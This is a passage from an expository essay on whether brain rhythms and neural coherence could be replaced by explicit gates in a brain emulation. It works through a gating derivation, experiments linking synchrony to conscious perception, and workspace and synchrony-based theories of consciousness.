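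Halving the strength of connections between inhibitory units severely impaired performance, while halving the strength of those between excitatory units had little effect. In one network, weakening the inhibition onto units that preferred one rule's cue made the network follow the other rule regardless of the cue. Interneurons recorded in mouse visual cortex changed their activity with the task in a similar way.

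The mouse data suggest that the brain has circuits that could serve as gates. The training result is weaker evidence about coherence, because units without spikes could hardly have learned a code based on spike timing.

### Routing through the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Their output neurons inhibit the thalamus. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* describes the direct pathway, in which the cortex excites neurons in the striatum that inhibit those output neurons, releasing part of the thalamus from inhibition.

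Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2010), in *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons*, used this arrangement to route signals in a model of 373,000 spiking neurons. Each area of the model's cortex represents a list of 250 numbers (a vector) in the activity of 10,000 neurons. Let V be the vector in the visual area and X the vector in the part of the thalamus that controls the route from the visual area to working memory. Working memory then receives

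V ⊗ X

where ⊗ is circular convolution, a kind of multiplication that combines two vectors into a third of the same length. If X is zero, nothing gets through. If X is the vector that acts like the number 1 in this multiplication, working memory receives a copy of V. Other values of X transform the signal on the way. The gate is thus a whole vector, which can change a message as well as strengthen or weaken it.

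The basal ganglia choose a rule by comparing how well each one fits the current contents of the cortex. The output neurons for the best rule stop firing, which lets other neurons set the activity of the thalamus. Stewart and colleagues found that the time needed to choose depends mainly on how quickly the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA wears off. They suggest this explains the roughly 50-millisecond cycle that psychologists infer from behaviour.

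Eliasmith et al. (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, built the Spaun model around an extended version of this mechanism. Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons, takes images of characters as input and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a pattern, without being modified between tasks. When it has stored a list and then receives an image of a question mark, the basal ganglia reroute information so that the stored list drives the arm. Spaun identified handwritten digits with 94% accuracy, compared with about 98% for people.

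Spaun is not an emulation, because its builders drew its neurons' properties at random from distributions instead of copying a particular brain. But it shows that a single routing mechanism can support varied behaviours without relying on coherence. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* uses the same approach in a spiking model of a global workspace.

Simpler models can also describe such circuits. In a thesis on the Attentional Routing Circuit, Bobier wrote a mathematical model of selective routing and then implemented it in spiking neurons, which routed signals consistently with the equations. This is good evidence that a few gate variables can summarize a neural gate, but not that they can summarize a rhythm.

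### From a rhythm to a gate

A short calculation gives the gate that would have the same average effect as a pair of rhythms. Suppose the sender's firing rate and the receiver's gain both follow a smooth wave:

sender's rate = r₀[1 + a cos(ωt)]

receiver's gain = k₀[1 + b cos(ωt − θ)]

The average rate is r₀ and the average gain is k₀. The numbers a and b, from 0 to 1, set how deeply the rate and gain vary, and ω is the angle the rhythm covers per second. As before, θ is how far the sender is ahead of the receiver, but here it is measured when the signal arrives, so it includes travel time.

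The signal transmitted at each moment is the rate times the gain:

r₀k₀[1 + a cos(ωt) + b cos(ωt − θ) + ab cos(ωt) cos(ωt − θ)]

Over a full cycle, the first two cosines average to zero. The product of cosines equals ½ cos θ + ½ cos(2ωt − θ), and the second of these terms also averages to zero. This leaves

average signal = r₀k₀[1 + (ab/2) cos θ]

With a and b both equal to 1, the average signal is 1.5 r₀k₀ when the two rhythms are in phase and 0.5 r₀k₀ when they are half a cycle apart. If they are incoherent, θ drifts through all angles, so cos θ averages to zero and the average signal is r₀k₀.

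Intermediate degrees of coherence fit in easily. If C is the coherence and θ̄ is the angle of the average arrow from the first section, then cos θ averages C cos θ̄, and the gate that replaces the rhythm is

G = k₀[1 + (ab/2) C cos θ̄]

In the earlier example, with three phase differences at 0° and one at 90°, C cos θ̄ is 0.75, so G is 1.375 k₀. A model that multiplies the sender's average rate by G delivers the same average signal as the rhythms would, if r₀ and θ change little within a cycle. A patch that flickers a few times per second meets this condition, since each gamma cycle lasts only about 20 milliseconds.

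Smooth waves select only weakly, because a coherent signal gets through at most 1.5 times as well as an incoherent one. Sharper volleys and narrower windows select more strongly. In the example with two senders, all 50 of A's volleys got through each second, but only 11 of B's 43 did. Gates of 1 and 0.26 reproduce those totals, so the derivation does not depend on the shape of the rhythm, although the formula for G does.

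### What the average leaves out

The calculation matches the average signal that reaches the receiver, but not necessarily the receiver's response. A signal concentrated in part of the cycle can cross a threshold that a steady signal with the same average stays below. Suppose the receiver responds only when its input exceeds 2r₀k₀. When the rhythms are in phase and a and b are both 1, the input peaks at 4r₀k₀ and stays above the threshold for 36% of the cycle. The gated model delivers a constant 1.5r₀k₀, which is below the threshold, so the receiver doesn't respond.

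The modeller can raise the gate to compensate, but no single value will be right for every signal strength. Averaged over the whole cycle, with time below threshold counted as zero, the rhythmic input exceeds the threshold by 0.46r₀k₀. A gate of 2.46k₀ gives the same excess. If the sender's rate then rises by half, the excess grows to 1.09r₀k₀ in the rhythmic receiver and 1.69r₀k₀ in the gated one. The modeller would need to fit a curve across signal strengths, which is feasible but takes more data.

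A fixed gate also does not respond to changes in frequency. In the entrainment example, the receiver's own frequency was 45 cycles per second and the sender ran at 50. They settled 39° apart, which makes G about 1.39k₀ if travel time is ignored. If the sender sped up to 52, perhaps because the patch became brighter, and the strength of its pull did not change, they would settle 61° apart and G would fall to 1.24k₀. At 54, with the same pull, the receiver could no longer stay locked to the sender, and G would fall to k₀.

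An extra delay on a one-way pathway does little lasting harm if the receiver locks onto the sender, because the receiver adjusts to the arriving volleys. But the pulvinar or another source may control the receiver's phase, and then 5 extra milliseconds at 50 cycles per second would lower the transmitted signal from 1.5r₀k₀ to r₀k₀, and 10 would lower it to 0.5r₀k₀. Damage to the insulation around nerve fibres slows conduction, so a person with such damage could lose routing that a gated model of their brain would keep.

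#### Learning from spike order

Many synapses change strength according to the order of spikes, a process called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Typically a synapse strengthens if the sender's spike arrives shortly before the receiver fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after. In a common model, the size of the change shrinks exponentially as the interval between the two spikes grows, with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds.

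Suppose both groups run at 50 cycles per second and each volley arrives 3 milliseconds before the receiver fires. The next volley then arrives 17 milliseconds after the receiver fires. The first pairing strengthens the synapse by 0.86 of the largest possible change and the second weakens it by 0.43, for a net gain of 0.43 per cycle. If each volley instead arrives 3 milliseconds after the receiver fires, the synapse has a net loss of 0.43 per cycle. The average firing rates are the same in both cases, so a gated model with a learning rule based on those rates would change the synapse in the same way both times. After enough learning, its connections would differ from the brain's.

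Gates can affect learning in other ways. Wang and Yang describe how synapses on a dendrite tend to strengthen when the dendrite is freed from inhibition, so a model could make learning depend on whether a gate is open. That rule would reproduce some of the brain's learning, but not the part that depends on which of two active groups of neurons fires first.

#### Influence in both directions

The receiver's rhythm can also affect the sender's. If the receiver shifts the sender's phase by 30°, it also shifts the sender's phase relation with every other group the sender projects to. Changing an explicit gate on one connection has no such effect on the others.

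Phases also constrain one another. If three groups, A, B and C, have the same frequency and travel times are ignored, A must be in phase with C whenever both are in phase with B. So rhythms cannot open the routes from A to B and from B to C while holding A and C half a cycle apart to close the route between them. Three separate gates could open the first two routes and close the third. Ten groups with a shared frequency have only nine independent phase differences, but up to 90 one-way connections, each of which could have its own gate. Travel times change which combinations are possible but add no independent phase differences. Unless the modeller imposes the same constraint, a gated model can therefore route signals in patterns that a coherence-based brain could not produce.

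Even the phase difference between two groups may be too simple a description. Ni, Harris and Gong (2024), in *Distributed and dynamical communication*, simulated several areas in which waves of activity move across the cortex and interact, quickly routing signals between areas. Such a model depends on the position of each wave at a given moment, which one gate per pair of areas does not represent.

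#### The electric field

A model without rhythms would have no gamma-band field potential, so its builder could not check it against gamma recordings. Weak electric fields can also slightly shift spike timing in brain slices, though how much this matters in an intact brain is uncertain. If the effect is small, a modeller can leave the field out without changing the routing much. Some theories of consciousness give the field a larger role.

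### Where the gate gets its value

The formula for G contains C and θ̄, so one way to set the gate is to calculate the phases of the two groups, which doesn't require simulating spikes. *Linear-Threshold Network Models for Describing and Analyzing Brain Dynamics* (2024) describes preliminary work on the stable phase shift between coupled oscillators in a network of firing-rate units. But a model that calculates phases still contains the rhythms, and its gate only summarizes their effect. By the definitions used here, it is a rhythmic rate model, or a phase model like the one Hays built, and it saves little computation beyond that needed for spikes. Because it still has frequencies, it can reproduce their effects on routing.

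A separate controller, rather than rhythms, could set the gate, as in Olshausen and colleagues' model, but this changes the causal structure. Under CTC, a bright patch could capture the receiver through its own rhythm, without any top-down signal. With a controller, the patch can capture the receiver only if the controller responds to brightness. Olshausen and colleagues' controller does respond to brightness, but the modeller has to build in each such influence.

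The difference would also appear after damage. Destroying a controller would disable all the routing that depends on it, whereas a coherence-based brain might have no single part whose loss had this effect. The objection disappears if disinhibition or the basal ganglia do the routing, because a model with explicit gates then copies the brain's causal structure, at least in outline.

Fitting the gates to recordings is the most practical option for a model of a particular person. Researchers would record brain activity while the person attends to red and then to green, and find the gate values that best reproduce the activity in each case. The model would probably work for patches like those in the recordings. It might fail with a much brighter green patch, since the fitted values don't capture how brightness changes the senders' rhythms.

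Sedatives are another example, since many of them make inhibition at synapses last longer. In the rough calculation of the gamma cycle, lengthening the decay of inhibition from 10 to 13 milliseconds would slow a rhythm of 43 cycles per second to 33. If the sedative slowed some groups more than others, it could break the coherence between them. The fitted model has no decay time for the drug to change, so the researchers would have to record again under sedation. Spaun does represent the decay of inhibition, which is one benefit of simulating spikes.

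Fitting gates to coherence itself can also mislead. In the source-mixing example, squared coherence tripled from 0.11 to 0.33 when the sender's power quadrupled, with no change in the connection. Putting that rise into the formula for G, with a and b at 1 and the rhythms in phase, would increase the gate by about 10%. The modeller should instead fit gates to a measure of how well the receiver follows the sender.

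### Disturbing the rhythm

Disturbing the rhythm is a direct way to tell a coherence-based brain from a gated model of it. Suppose a person is attending to the red patch, and an experimenter shifts the receiver's rhythm half a cycle relative to the red sender's without changing either group's average firing rate. With smooth waves and a and b at 1, the transmitted signal would fall from 1.5r₀k₀ to 0.5r₀k₀, a loss of two thirds. Scrambling the phase relation from one cycle to the next would reduce the original signal by a third. The gated model has no phase to disturb, so given the same average input it would transmit the red sender's signal as before.

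Flicker is the easiest disturbance to apply, but a weak one, because the cortex follows fast flicker poorly. If a person could still attend normally during the flicker, the rhythm might have persisted too, so the experimenter would need recordings showing that coherence between the relevant groups of neurons had changed.

Electrical or magnetic stimulation can reach the cortex more directly, but it may also change how much the neurons fire. The experimenter should apply any change in average drive to the model as well. Otherwise, the brain and the model might respond differently only because one received extra current.

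Drebitz and colleagues have already done a version of this test with single pulses in monkeys, leaving the rhythm alone and varying when the volley arrived. The monkeys missed about twice as many targets when the volley arrived at the most effective phase of V4's rhythm as when it arrived at the least effective one. With a slow gate between V2 and V4, the disturbance would be the same at every phase. A gated model could therefore match the average number of misses but could not predict which pulses would cause them.

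This result counts against a slow gate, at least when V4's gamma rhythm is strong, but it doesn't establish that the brain selects signals by coherence, because other mechanisms are also sensitive to timing. Kremkow and colleagues' gate relies on a delay of a millisecond or two between excitation and inhibition. In the cortical network in *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity*, precisely timed inputs can open or close the few connections on which a path of activity depends. Neither mechanism requires a rhythm, and a disturbance that changed spike timing could disrupt both. The experiment would need the whole-cycle delay described earlier as a control to single out coherence.

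If the test instead showed that a confirmed change in coherence left both routing and average firing rates unchanged, the brain would not have needed the coherence for that task. Coherence might then be only a by-product of signals arriving, as the source-mixing model suggests. In the derivation, this corresponds to b = 0, because the receiver's gain does not vary with phase, and the gate is k₀ however coherent the rhythms are. The monkeys' results make b = 0 unlikely for V4 during strong gamma rhythms, but b could be small elsewhere or when the rhythm is weak.

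The model could then leave out the rhythms without routing signals any worse, but the modeller would still have to explain how attention changes k₀ or r₀. Disinhibition could change the gain, and the senders' firing rates could change the size of the signal. Coherence would no longer be useful for setting gates, even as a rough guide. The rhythms might still be needed for other things, such as learning. Synapses that learn from spike order would still respond to which group fired first, so a model without rhythms could route signals correctly at first and gradually drift away from the brain it copies.

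## Experiments on coherence and conscious perception

A gated model could send every signal to the right place and still lack something that experience depends on. To find out whether coherence might be what is missing, researchers keep a stimulus the same, or nearly so, and compare the times people see it with the times they don't. If synchrony between brain areas appears only when people see the stimulus, it is somehow related to seeing, but how is much harder to establish.

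### Rival images

When each eye looks at a different picture, people see the two pictures alternate every few seconds instead of a blend. Researchers call this binocular rivalry. It is useful for studying conscious perception because the light entering the eyes stays the same while the experience changes.

In 1997, eight years before he proposed CTC, Pascal Fries published a study of rivalry with Roelfsema and other colleagues, *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake cats that had squinted from an early age and so saw through one eye at a time. They showed the two eyes conflicting patterns and inferred which one a cat saw from which one it tracked. Neurons that responded to the pattern the cat saw became more synchronous, and their gamma rhythm became more regular. Neurons that responded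 to the other pattern became less synchronous, and their gamma rhythm became less regular. Firing rates did not change in either group.

At this stage of the visual system, then, a model that tracked only average firing rates would not show which pattern the cat saw. Gates on the area's outgoing connections would have to determine that. In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999) proposed that neurons further along respond better to spikes that arrive together, so synchrony controls which signals reach awareness. This explanation anticipates CTC, but the recordings showed synchrony within one area, so they provide no direct evidence about coherence between areas.

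*Increased Synchronization of Neuromagnetic Responses during Conscious Perception* (Srinivasan, Russell and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people were shown a red vertical grating in one eye and a blue horizontal grating in the other. Each grating flickered at its own rate, so the brain's response to each could be identified. Participants reported which grating they saw while 148 sensors around the head recorded magnetic fields. When a person saw a grating, the response at its flicker rate usually grew stronger, and coherence at that rate rose between widely separated sensors, within and across the two halves of the brain.

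A single active area could produce much of this pattern, because its magnetic field reaches many sensors at once. Suppose two distant sensors both pick up a source at the back of the head, and each also has independent noise as strong as the source's signal. Their coherence is 0.5. If the source's power doubles when the person sees the grating, the coherence rises to 0.67. According to *Distinct MEG correlates of conscious experience, perceptual reversals and stabilization* (2014), later flicker studies found changes mainly in early visual areas, and one of them found that a few sources there could explain the apparently widespread synchrony.

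The screen also set the rhythm, at a rate well below the gamma band. Even if the coherence did reach distant areas, it would show how far each grating's signal spread, not whether the areas had synchronized their own rhythms.

### Seen and unseen words

In 2007, Melloni, Molina and colleagues measured the brain's own gamma rhythms instead (*Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*). They showed 15 people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a meaningless pattern, called a mask, shown for 67 milliseconds before and after it. About half a second later a second word appeared, and participants indicated whether the two words were the same. The researchers changed the brightness of the masks to make the first word easy to see or invisible. Participants answered correctly on 94.5% of trials when the word was visible and on 52.2%, close to guessing,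 when it was invisible.

The brain still processed the invisible words. In a separate experiment, 20 people sorted visible words into natural and manmade things. They were 15 milliseconds faster when an invisible word shown just before belonged to the same category.

In the main experiment, the researchers recorded voltages at 64 scalp electrodes and subtracted the response to the masks alone. For each of the 2,016 pairs of electrodes, they measured how steady the phase difference was from trial to trial, using the average arrow from the first section.

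Gamma activity at single electrodes rose by a similar amount for seen and unseen words. But between 80 and 130 milliseconds after a word appeared, signals at 50 to 57 cycles per second were more synchronous across the head when participants saw it. That window is less than three cycles long at these frequencies. The synchrony linked many pairs of electrodes over the back, upper rear and front of the head for seen words, but only a few pairs for unseen words. Later differences included a larger voltage wave for seen words, which peaked at about 240 milliseconds, and a stronger theta rhythm (here 5 to 6 cycles per second) over the front of the head.

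Melloni and colleagues had good reasons to reject a single spreading source as the explanation for the synchrony. Such a source reaches all electrodes at the same instant, but the phase differences they measured were not centred on zero. Distant electrodes also synchronized more often than close ones.

Because the analysis averages across trials, the phase difference between two areas can look steady even if neither affects the other, as long as a word triggers gamma waves in both with the same timing on every trial. Seen words might trigger waves with more consistent timing than unseen words. The researchers found no difference in gamma strength or in the average response to the word during the burst, but timing can become more consistent without changing the strength, and before comparing the average responses they had filtered out frequencies above 20 cycles per second, which include gamma.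 The statistical evidence is also modest. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.044, in a time window they had chosen because the conditions differed there.

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from 176 sites inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. They showed words for 29 milliseconds between two masks, which hid them, or left out the second mask so that the words were visible. Invisible words produced gamma activity but no long-distance synchrony, while visible words increased long-distance synchrony in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles per second). Effects on the recorded voltage lasted 60 milliseconds on average for invisible words and 378 milliseconds for visible words.

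Both experiments link seeing a word with long-distance synchrony, but they disagree about its frequency and timing. Wolf Singer, who worked on both the cat study and Melloni's, discusses the conflict in his 2015 chapter *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*. He notes that synchrony in the patients rose only 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word, and suggests that Gaillard's team could have missed an earlier burst because most of their electrode pairs lay within a single area. Dehaene and Changeux's 2011 review counts long-distance synchrony in either band as a marker of conscious access. Researchers with this much freedom over frequency and timing have a good chance of finding some synchrony that fits.

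Gaillard and colleagues also point out that masking degrades the visual signal itself, so their two conditions differed in more than conscious perception. Visible words affected 121 of the 176 sites and invisible words only 43. Source mixing increases with signal strength, so it could explain the extra coherence for visible words.

### How long the synchrony lasts

The burst of long-distance gamma synchrony that Melloni's team found lasted about a tenth of a second at most, and was statistically reliable for only half of that. People are normally aware of a word they read for longer, so if the synchrony were the awareness itself, it should not stop so soon. By the time the later voltage wave peaked, the synchrony had shrunk to the left rear of the head. Gamma synchrony may therefore help to bring new content into awareness, but something else would have to keep it there.

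A related but weaker objection is that participants also saw the masks and the blank screen, which did not seem to produce a burst. It is weaker because the researchers subtracted the response to the masks before looking for synchrony.

Engel and colleagues answered a similar challenge in 1999. Antti Revonsuo's group had asked people to fuse patterns of random dots into a single image with depth. Gamma activity rose while the image was forming but not while people continued to look at it. Engel and colleagues replied that the group had measured only the strength of gamma at single electrodes, and that coherence between electrodes can change even when that strength does not. They also suspected that continuous viewing required little synchrony because the participants already knew what they would see.

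Singer largely accepts that the burst is too short to sustain awareness. In his chapter, under *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*, he proposes that the burst transfers content into awareness and the slower theta rhythm maintains it. The bursts may also recur. *Rhythms of Consciousness* (2009) reported a rivalry experiment in which gamma synchrony between frontal and parietal areas rose around each switch from one image to the other, in bursts that repeated at the theta rhythm. Singer suggests that gamma might update the contents of experience every few hundred milliseconds while theta provides continuity.

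The evidence for theta's role in this is weak. Melloni and colleagues measured the strength of theta at frontal electrodes, not its synchrony between areas. They had to analyse nearly the whole gap between the two words at once, so they could not tell whether theta rose after the burst. The task also required participants to remember the word for half a second. Theta is associated with short-term memory, so it may have reflected remembering the word, which may not be the same as continuing to experience it.

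The same uncertainty weakens the objection that the early burst is too brief. Melloni and colleagues suggest that the lasting activity in other experiments may reflect storage in memory, and that the experience itself may end sooner. They leave open whether the early burst is the neural basis of awareness or only starts the processes from which awareness emerges.

Singer gives coherence a larger role elsewhere in the chapter. He writes that conscious experience arises only when information from many areas is bound into one coherent representation, and that the precision and stability of synchrony may indicate when this has happened. A signal that only transfers content can stop once the content has arrived, but if experience consists of a coherent state, that state has to last as long as the experience. On Singer's account, some form of coherence must therefore continue after the gamma burst,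 and the word experiment did not show one.

### The Cogitate test

Showing pictures for longer removes the doubt about how long the experience continues. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Their consortium, Cogitate, included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, who agreed on the predictions before analysing the data. Because participants saw every picture clearly, the researchers looked for synchrony that depended on whether people saw, for example, a face or an object, and checked how long it lasted.

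Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters predicted gamma synchrony between early visual areas (V1 and V2) and areas specialized for faces or objects, lasting as long as the experience did. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted brief gamma or beta synchrony between the specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared.

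The recordings matched neither prediction. In patients with electrodes inside the skull, synchrony between specialized and early visual areas rose for less than 0.75 seconds, and only at 2 to 25 cycles per second. Most of it came from the response that each picture triggers at a fixed time, which is also a problem for Melloni's result. During the predicted period, synchrony with the prefrontal cortex did not depend on the picture. Magnetic recordings from 65 people did show synchrony with both regions that depended on the picture, but it was again early, low in frequency and mostly a triggered response.

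Some of these negative results are weak. The researchers calculated how many times better the data fit the absence of the predicted synchrony than its presence. For the electrodes inside the skull, the ratios ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for early visual areas and from 2.62 to 5.32 for the prefrontal cortex. A ratio near 1 is almost no evidence either way, and a ratio of 5 is moderate evidence of absence. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Phase is also hard to estimate when each electrode records from a large population of neurons.

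The consortium then ignored phase and measured whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. By this measure, the specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex were connected in the gamma range during the period that global workspace theory predicts, for both faces and objects. Object areas connected only briefly with early visual areas, and face areas hardly at all. This analysis was exploratory, but it matters for emulation because the strength of fast gamma activity correlates with how much neurons fire. A gated model could therefore reproduce firing that rises and falls together in two areas, but not a steady phase relation. The earlier phase test did not find a lasting phase relation in the gamma band.

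According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the more important lesson of the Cogitate results is about the measurements, not the theories. Ferrante and colleagues note that they had no single-neuron recordings and that animal studies could help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

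### Why the correlation cannot decide

Suppose that a content is conscious when many systems in the brain can use it, and that coherence is how it reaches them. Seen words should then come with long-distance coherence and unseen words without it. Now suppose that coherence is itself part of the experience. The prediction is the same. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence:

odds after the experiment = odds before × P(result | coherence delivers) / P(result | coherence is part of the experience)

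If the result has a probability of 0.9 under both theories, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the experiment doesn't change the odds between the theories. Testing more people would make the correlation more certain but would still not change the odds. Coherence could also be a by-product of signals arriving, as critics argue it was in the attention studies in monkeys, and we would then expect the same correlation.

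How long coherence lasts can help show whether it is part of the experience or only delivers its content. If it is part of the experience, it should last as long as the experience does, so seeing a picture clearly without lasting coherence is evidence against this view. If it only delivers the content, it may stop after delivery, though it need not. The Cogitate result therefore slightly favours delivery, unless the relevant coherence occurs on a scale too fine for the electrodes to detect.

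The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected more broadly to the cat study, arguing that synchrony might be a distant cause of awareness, like the brain's oxygen supply, or merely a sign of some other process that produces it. Engel and colleagues conceded that their experiment did not prove causation. They wrote that proof would require abolishing synchrony without disturbing any other relevant feature of neural activity, which they thought very unlikely to happen soon in vertebrates. They cited experiments on insects in which drugs blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates and made the animals worse at telling stimuli apart.

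That test could show that perception needs synchrony, but not why. If the word disappeared from awareness when the synchrony stopped, the signal might no longer have got through, or the synchrony might itself have been part of the experience.

To test whether coherence only delivers a signal or is also part of conscious experience, researchers would have to remove the coherence and restore the delivery by other means. With smooth waves, scrambling the phase relation reduces the signal by a third, and raising the receiver's average gain by half makes up the loss. The researchers would then test whether people could still match, name and remember a displayed word as well as before, and whether distant brain areas still tracked it equally well. If coherence only delivers the signal, people should see the word normally. If it is part of the experience, the experience should change or disappear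 even though the word is still available.

That change would be difficult to detect, because people have to use the content to describe what they see. If the word remains available in every respect, they will describe it the same way whichever theory is right. A partial failure, in which people matched words as accurately as before but said they saw nothing, would be more informative. It would suggest that the phase relation matters for more than the task, though defenders of the delivery view could answer that the word had reached the systems that do the matching but not those that produce the report. If reports stayed normal, anyone who still held that coherence is part of the experience would have to claim that people were describing experiences they no longer had, or now had in a different form.

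## Whether theories of consciousness need the timing itself

Experiments have linked synchrony to seeing, but they have not shown whether it is part of an experience or only helps to deliver the content. Theorists disagree about this, and so about whether a gated model could be conscious. Global workspace theorists see synchrony as one way to make information available and think another would do as well. The philosopher Yates (2018), in *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, treats synchrony as part of what it is to have an experience. Another philosopher, Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, suspects that the rhythms must physically exist in the system and that a program calculating them would not be enough.

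### Making information available

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that many specialized systems in the brain work side by side without consciousness. In the neuronal version that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of these systems at once, including those for speech, memory, planning and action. If the flicker of the red patch affects only the system that moves the hand, the person might press the button without being aware of the flicker. If they can also mention the flicker, remember it and decide to ignore it, they are conscious of it.

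In the theory, rhythms are part of how the brain achieves this. In a 2001 passage that Yates quotes, Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote that attention draws the neurons representing a content into "a brain-scale state of coherent activity". But they identified the experience with the resulting availability, not with the coherence. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still hold this view. They write that being conscious of something is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and conclude that machines could mimic it. Gaillard and colleagues also note that early versions of the theory made no prediction about which frequencies conscious access would affect.

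This is the most favourable theory for a gated model. If the gates make the red flicker available to the same systems as in the brain, the model meets the theory's main condition without gamma cycles. But a gate of 0.9 from V1 to V4 passes the red signal to only one target, and to meet the condition the model would have to open routes to many targets at about the same time.

Explicit gating would also have to keep most other contents out of the workspace. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* describes the workspace as having limited capacity, and conscious access as beginning with a sudden "ignition" of activity roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. A model with a separate gate on every connection could make dozens of contents available at once, which a brain cannot do, so the modeller would have to make the gates compete, as Olshausen and colleagues' control neurons do. Ignition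 doesn't require a rhythm, because populations that strongly excite one another can jump from a low firing rate to a high one when their input crosses a threshold.

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider distinguish global availability (C1) from self-monitoring (C2), which gives a person a sense of being certain or of having made an error. Dehaene and Naccache require both of a conscious machine, and a gated model might have C1 without C2. Suppose that people's confidence in having seen the flicker depended partly on how tightly the spikes bunched together. The gated model has no spikes, so it would need another variable to represent the bunching. The modeller could add one, but only after finding out what the brain uses.

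A published reply, *Conscious machines defining questions*, objects that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider asked the wrong question. It argues that the issue is whether machines have subjective experiences, such as seeing colours or feeling emotions, and notes that their review left this to its last paragraph as a philosophical matter. The objection applies equally to a model of a brain, because two systems could make the same information available and we could still ask whether either feels anything.

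Workspace theorists can answer that the question does not arise if experience is the same thing as availability. But Dehaene and Naccache introduced that identification in 2001 as a postulate. Evidence that people's conscious contents are widely available, and their unconscious ones are not, fits the postulate, but it would fit equally well if availability always came with some further feature of the brain that experience also required.

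### Synchrony as part of experience

Yates approaches synchrony through the problem of how experiences can cause anything. Suppose a person sees the red patch flicker and says so. The experience seems to cause the words, but the person's neural activity seems to be enough to cause them by itself, which would make the experience redundant.

Identifying the experience with the neural activity would remove the redundancy, but it would also mean that only creatures with brains much like ours could have experiences. Yates, like most philosophers, finds that implausible. Functionalism avoids this consequence, because very different creatures could have states with the same causal role. But Yates thinks it brings the redundancy back, because a functional state gets all its powers from whatever plays the role. For example, a beam's rigidity is its capacity to bear a load without bending, but only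 the electric forces between its atoms keep it from bending.

Yates therefore looks for a property that physically different systems can share but that has causal powers of its own. His main example is the shape of a water molecule, in which two hydrogen atoms are bonded to an oxygen atom at an angle of about 104.5°. The oxygen attracts the shared electrons more strongly, so each bond has a negative end and a positive end. Because the bonds meet at an angle, these two separations of charge do not cancel, as they would if the atoms lay in a straight line, and the molecule as a whole is polar. Polarity helps to keep water liquid at room temperature and lets microwaves heat it.

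Yates argues that nobody can fully explain why water is polar without referring to the shape of its molecule. A classroom model made of three plastic balls has the same shape, though its materials and distances are different. The atoms and the distances between them give the molecule its shape, and the shape, together with the charges, makes it polar. Yates concludes that the shape has this power because of the shape it is, and does not inherit it from the atoms and distances.

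Yates treats neural synchrony as a counterpart in time, with the phase difference between two groups of neurons corresponding to the angle between the bonds. He allows a steady lag between the two rhythms, so his "synchrony" includes what earlier sections call coherence. Groups with different frequencies, distances and connections can all be synchronous. He bases synchrony's causal power on CTC's claim that synchronous groups communicate efficiently and selectively.

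Synchrony has its effects only under certain conditions, as a molecule's shape does. A bent molecule is polar only if its atoms attract electrons unequally. Synchrony helps two groups of neurons communicate only if the groups are connected and the receiver's sensitivity varies with the phase of its rhythm. Neurons in two people's brains might happen to oscillate in step, but no signal would pass between them.

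#### From synchrony to consciousness

Yates connects this to consciousness through representationalism, the view that having an experience is representing something in a particular way. The brain can also represent things unconsciously, as experiments with invisible words show, so a representationalist must say what distinguishes conscious representation. Workspace theorists say it is global availability, while Yates proposes synchrony.

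He proposes that consciously seeing an apple requires two things. First, oscillations in electric potential represent the apple. Second, perceptual systems and enough higher cognitive systems represent it together, kept synchronous by the connections between them. The higher systems might classify the object as an apple, recognize it as food or plan to pick it up. The degree of consciousness rises as more of them join in, and which ones join in affects the kind of consciousness.

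Yates also requires more sharing than some workspace theorists do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described conscious contents as needing clout rather than fame, meaning that they must be able to influence other systems but need not be represented throughout them. Yates requires fame too, because the higher systems must represent the apple in synchrony with the visual ones. A gated model could provide both, since its gates could spread the apple's representation to all the same systems, but it would lack the synchrony.

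Yates offers this theory as a sketch and says it is probably too simple to be correct. He mainly wants to show that a theory of this kind would solve the redundancy problem. If experience consists partly of synchrony, and synchrony has causal powers of its own, then an experience can have effects of its own without being tied to human neurons.

#### His replies to objections

One objection is that explaining communication by synchrony is circular, because groups of neurons become synchronous by communicating. Yates answers that synchrony between a group representing an apple and a higher area can still explain why a rival group, representing a pear, fails to reach that area. Synchrony can also explain later communication, including how the first group keeps the apple represented in the higher area and why that area quickly registers a fly landing on the apple.

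The reply removes the circularity, but it assumes that synchrony affects communication. In the formula for the gate G, b measures how much the receiver's gain varies with phase. If b were 0, synchrony could not route signals. Experience would then include a component that made no difference to routing, and Yates would need some other effect of synchrony to solve the redundancy problem. Drebitz and colleagues' experiment gives the assumption some support, but only for V4 during strong gamma rhythms.

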